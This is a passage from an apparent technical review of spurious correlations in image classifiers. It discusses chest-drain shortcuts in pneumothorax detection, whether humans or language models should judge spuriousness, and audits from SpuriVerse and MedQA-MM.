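Participants had asked for more photographs so that they could check their descriptions, and newer tools make this possible. *VISLIX* (2025) uses a vision-language model and a language model to explain each slice, and lets people create their own slices by typing queries. *GH-ESD* (2025) starts from hypotheses and scores how well each object in the data matches them. It accepts a hypothesis if errors increase consistently with the score, which avoids a sharp boundary between images inside and outside a slice.

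Testing a named attribute takes far fewer counterexamples than finding an unnamed one. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time and gets five of ten counterexamples wrong. The chance of at least five errors by luck is about 0.006%, so such a false alarm would be unlikely even after testing all 224 candidates in the concept bank of *Discover and Cure*. With only two counterexamples, the classifier would get both wrong by luck 0.25% of the time, and 224 tests would produce a false alarm about half the time.

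However, better names and tests do not guarantee better discoveries. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains slices using a classifier's own predictions of named concepts, and traces one set of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds to a wrong prediction of "medium size". For slices that matched no known group, the paper could offer only a qualitative evaluation, so it has no figure for unknown failures to compare with Domino's 73%.

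When real counterexamples are missing, one option is to generate them. Delzer and Bender also tested Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which alters each image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the altered image really belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the method adds the image to the training data with its original label. The method needs no group labels, and Bender and others had earlier used it successfully on data with no counterexamples. In the *Reproducibility study*, it had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine dataset versions. On asymmetric CelebA Blond it reached 87.2%, while the best other method reached 78.6% with true group labels.

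The teacher supplied information that the other methods lacked. It was a network that the researchers had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. On asymmetric Camelyon17, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with the method. The researchers could not find out why, because they lacked the expertise to tell whether the altered tissue still looked real and which class it belonged to.

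## Who or what can judge that an attribute is spurious?

Nobody can judge whether an attribute is spurious without knowing what the classifier is for, even with the medical expertise that Delzer and Bender lacked.

Suppose a network predicts "positive" whenever an X-ray shows a chest drain. The drain is spurious if the task is to find patients with untreated collapsed lungs, because they don't have a drain, but it is the core attribute if the task is to find patients who have been treated. The network and its predictions could be the same in both cases.

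The claim that the network relies on the drain is separate from the claim that it should not. An experiment can settle the first. Adebayo and colleagues use a spurious score that counts how often adding an attribute changes the prediction, and this score would be the same for both tasks. They offer no such measure for the second claim. They define a spurious signal as one that predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data, and write that "domain expertise is ultimately required" to decide which signals are spurious.

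An attribute may be spurious for one part of a system but necessary for the system as a whole. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a system for finding collapsed lungs that radiologists have missed. The system detects collapsed lungs and chest drains separately, searches the radiologist's report for a mention of the disease, and picks out possible missed cases among the patients without a drain. The drain is spurious for detecting collapsed lungs, but the system needs it to exclude patients whose collapsed lungs doctors already know about.

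### The case for a human judge

Training data doesn't show what a classifier is for. X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" could be used to train a classifier to find emergencies or to count past cases, and a drain would be legitimate evidence for the count. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a clinician described the intended use, and a coding agent turned the request into a written specification for the clinician to check, including the clinical objective and the kind of error to avoid. The partial correlation that measured the classifier's reliance on drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on X-rays with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role.

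Context can also be useful even when it isn't part of the class. An umbrella is reasonable evidence of rain, and misleads only when someone carries one in sunshine. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected questions about images in which such cues lead vision-language models to the wrong answer. They then trained one model, Llama-3.2-11B, on generated images with such cues. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on new questions with other misleading cues, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. They suggest that part of models' normal performance depends on these cues.

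The generated images may have caused some of that loss. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lost no accuracy on ordinary questions when trained on the original photographs instead, although its accuracy on the misleading ones rose only from 35.2% to 45.6%. Still, banning all context would probably make many classifiers worse, so someone has to decide which context is acceptable.

### The case against relying on people

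People can't judge a pattern they can't see, such as the hospital differences that Zech and colleagues found, unless a program points it out.

Many human judges also lack the relevant knowledge. Crowd workers can usually tell an object from its background but can't be expected to know whether a shadow on an X-ray is a sign of disease. Students without medical training were able to mark drains for *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, but they only had to recognise a drain, not decide whether it was spurious.

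Chen and colleagues object that human inspection does not scale. How serious this is depends on how often someone has to repeat the judgement. If a classifier has one fixed task, a person can judge "chest drain" once for all X-rays. Even a first pass through ImageNet took Neuhaus and colleagues only 13 hours. *Finding Spuriously Correlated Visual Attributes* (Teotia, Mao and Vondrick, 2022) translates a network's features into named attributes, which are easier for a person to judge than unexplained features. But if every image comes with a different question, as in a medical exam, the drain may be spurious for one question and essential for the next, so someone would have to judge it for each question.

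### Automatic rules

Several rules could replace human judgment of whether an attribute is spurious. The chest drain example shows how each rule can go wrong and where it still depends on a human choice.

One rule treats an attribute as spurious if a model's accuracy differs greatly between images with and without it. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* cites an earlier detector whose sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs it found, dropped by 13.2% on data without chest drains. A low enough threshold would correctly flag the drain, but the threshold of 30 percentage points that Yang and colleagues use would miss it. A classifier for treated patients would probably show an even larger gap, because it would have little other evidence when the drain was out of view. The rule would then wrongly flag the drain, which is the core attribute for that task. People choose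 the threshold and the groups to compare, and the gap is only evidence that the model relies on the attribute.

Another rule is to call an attribute spurious if its correlation with the label is unstable. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers call correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change. *Discover and Cure* ranks concepts on this basis. But if all hospitals treat collapsed lungs in much the same way, the drain will predict the disease equally well in all of them and will pass as a core attribute. Comparing X-rays from before and after treatment would expose it, but a person would have to think of that comparison, probably because they already suspected the treatment. Ye and colleagues also describe a spurious relationship as coincidental or due to an outside variable, but the drain fits neither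 description because doctors insert it to treat the disease.

Chen and colleagues call a concept spurious if the model relies on it although it rarely appears with the class in unbiased data. More than 70% of the pneumothorax cases in one collection of X-rays had a drain, according to *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, so a classifier that relied on drains would be using a "causal" concept under this rule. Conversely, a rare but reliable sign of disease would count as spurious. Someone still has to decide which data are unbiased. Pooling several datasets, as Chen and colleagues do, would not help with drains, because they really are common among patients with collapsed lungs. The right comparison would be with untreated patients, which again depends on the purpose of the classifier.

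A language model's general knowledge works better for this example. In the experiment by Fel and colleagues, Claude scored one drain feature 9 out of 10 for being spurious and explained that it showed a drain crossing the chest. But the instructions had already stated the classifier's task, and the same score would be wrong for a classifier that finds treated patients. The person who writes the instructions decides what the classifier should detect, and the language model then judges whether a drain is medical evidence of it.

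Language models can still get the purpose wrong after someone has stated it. The agent in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* wrote a user guide for its pneumothorax classifier that recommends a threshold with few false alarms, which finds only about 60% of collapsed lungs. The stated reason is that a missed case does more harm than a false alarm, but that is a reason to accept more false alarms and miss fewer cases. A clinician who read the guide would probably notice the contradiction.

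### SpuriVerse: two annotators and a model

Yang and colleagues divided the work between GPT-4o and people. They began with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and kept the ones GPT-4o got wrong. For each error, GPT-4o judged whether a spurious correlation had caused it and proposed the attributes responsible. Human annotators saw the image, the question, the wrong answer and the correct one, decided whether they agreed, and edited the proposed attributes where necessary.

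The researchers then tested the remaining attributes. For each one, a language model described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the attribute and one without, and an image generator drew ten pictures of each. People checked the pictures and corrected the descriptions. An attribute passed if any of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with it than on those without it.

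| Stage | Cases left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by GPT-4o | 11,225 | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o blames a spurious correlation | 1,717 | 15.3% |
| Annotators agree | 194 | 11.3% |
| Accuracy test passed | 124 | 63.9% |

The annotators rejected almost nine in ten cases that GPT-4o had accepted. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation" and asked for the top two attributes. A more neutral question might have produced fewer false positives. Nobody reviewed the 9,508 errors that GPT-4o had rejected, so the number of real cases it missed is unknown. Yang and colleagues also don't report how many of the proposed attributes the annotators rewrote.

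The only two annotators were members of the research team, and some of their decisions are debatable. The final set includes a mannequin that a model took for a real person, which looks more like an ordinary recognition error than reliance on a spurious attribute. In the largest category, 37.1% of the set, the most eye-catching object distracted the model. For example, it described a person jumping in the centre instead of the person sitting in the corner. The accuracy test could not remove such cases, because a distracting object lowers accuracy whether or not it is correlated with the answer.

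The test is also noisy because it uses only ten pictures on each side. If a model were right 80% of the time with or without the attribute, and the pictures were independent, it would still show a gap of at least 30 points in the required direction about 8% of the time. With three models, the chance that at least one would show such a gap could be as high as 22%.

### MedQA-MM: from candidates to expert validation

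Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, audited 7,706 medical exam questions with images. They define a shortcut as a signal that helps a model choose the right answer without the reasoning that the question is meant to test. They apply this definition to each question separately, because a chest tube may be exactly what one question asks about and give away the answer to another. They therefore treat automatic detections as candidates, and distinguish four levels of evidence:

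1. **Screened:** a rule or a language model has flagged the cue.
2. **Supported by ablation:** models can still answer the question when part of the input, such as the image, is missing.
3. **Supported by repair:** models answer differently after a small edit removes or neutralises the cue.
4. **Validated by experts:** medical experts agree that the edited question is still valid and that the edit weakens the shortcut.

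The first level is weak evidence. Of 1,347 candidates that involved tubes, implants or other traces of treatment, 1,290 (95.8%) were not shortcuts, 48 (3.6%) were borderline and only 9 (0.7%) were confirmed.

A language model, not a group of experts, decided which of these candidates counted as "confirmed". It followed written instructions, such as accepting a device as legitimate evidence if the question asks what the device is. Wang and colleagues recommend excluding the nine confirmed cases or asking an expert about them. They did not try to repair these cases, because removing a tube or an implant can change the medical content of the image. Chest drains are therefore hard to take beyond the second level.

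Experts did review samples of other repairs. The five reviewers were two senior clinicians and three medically trained annotators.

| Repair | Reviewed | Valid | Minor concern | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded answer options | 150 | 142 | 8 | 0 |
| Patient details removed or made neutral | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrows and other marks removed from images | 46 | 45 | 1 | 0 |

The reviewers also judged that 91 of the 150 reworded questions had improved, 57 had partly improved and 2 had not. These high approval rates apply only to repairs that had passed automatic checks, and for the marks on images, only 200 of 370 attempted repairs passed. The rates therefore show that the checks removed most bad edits, but not how many of the original candidates an expert would have called shortcuts.

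The repairs also show whether a model depends on a cue that it mentions. Without the marks, MedGemma-27B lost only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lost 3.75 points. An expert could reasonably call the same arrow a shortcut for both models, but only Qwen3.5-35B-A3B seems to depend on such marks to any real extent.

### Language models compared with experts

No study yet seems to have had experts and language models judge whether the same image attributes are spurious. Two comparisons from 2026 come close.

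Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label whether the text of a question had led a model to ignore decisive evidence in the image. It labelled 32 of 300 wrong answers "yes". A panel of three medical experts reviewed 100 of the 300 and agreed with 92% of the labels. Because most labels were "no", two judges would agree on about 73% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.703. This is good agreement, but the judges were assessing why a model had made a mistake, which is closer to judging whether a model relies on an attribute than whether the attribute is spurious.

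*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports a less favourable result. A language model and a panel of three psychologists judged whether 723 candidate features of another language model were valid. The judging model accepted 286 and the psychologists accepted 138, with 103 in common. The model thus accepted about three quarters of the features that the psychologists did, but they rejected nearly two thirds of its selections. These figures imply a kappa of about 0.31. The researchers responded by having a psychologist check the judging model's labels and send uncertain cases to a panel of three.

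In this study and in SpuriVerse, the language model accepted far more candidates than people did. That is tolerable for a first screening, since people can discard the extra ones, but they would never see the quarter of valid features that the language model missed.

It would be fairly easy to compare radiologists with a language model directly, using the 120 X-ray features that Fel and colleagues selected. Both could score each feature for spuriousness twice, once for a classifier that finds untreated collapsed lungs and once for a classifier that finds treated patients. A competent judge should score the drain features high the first time and low the second.
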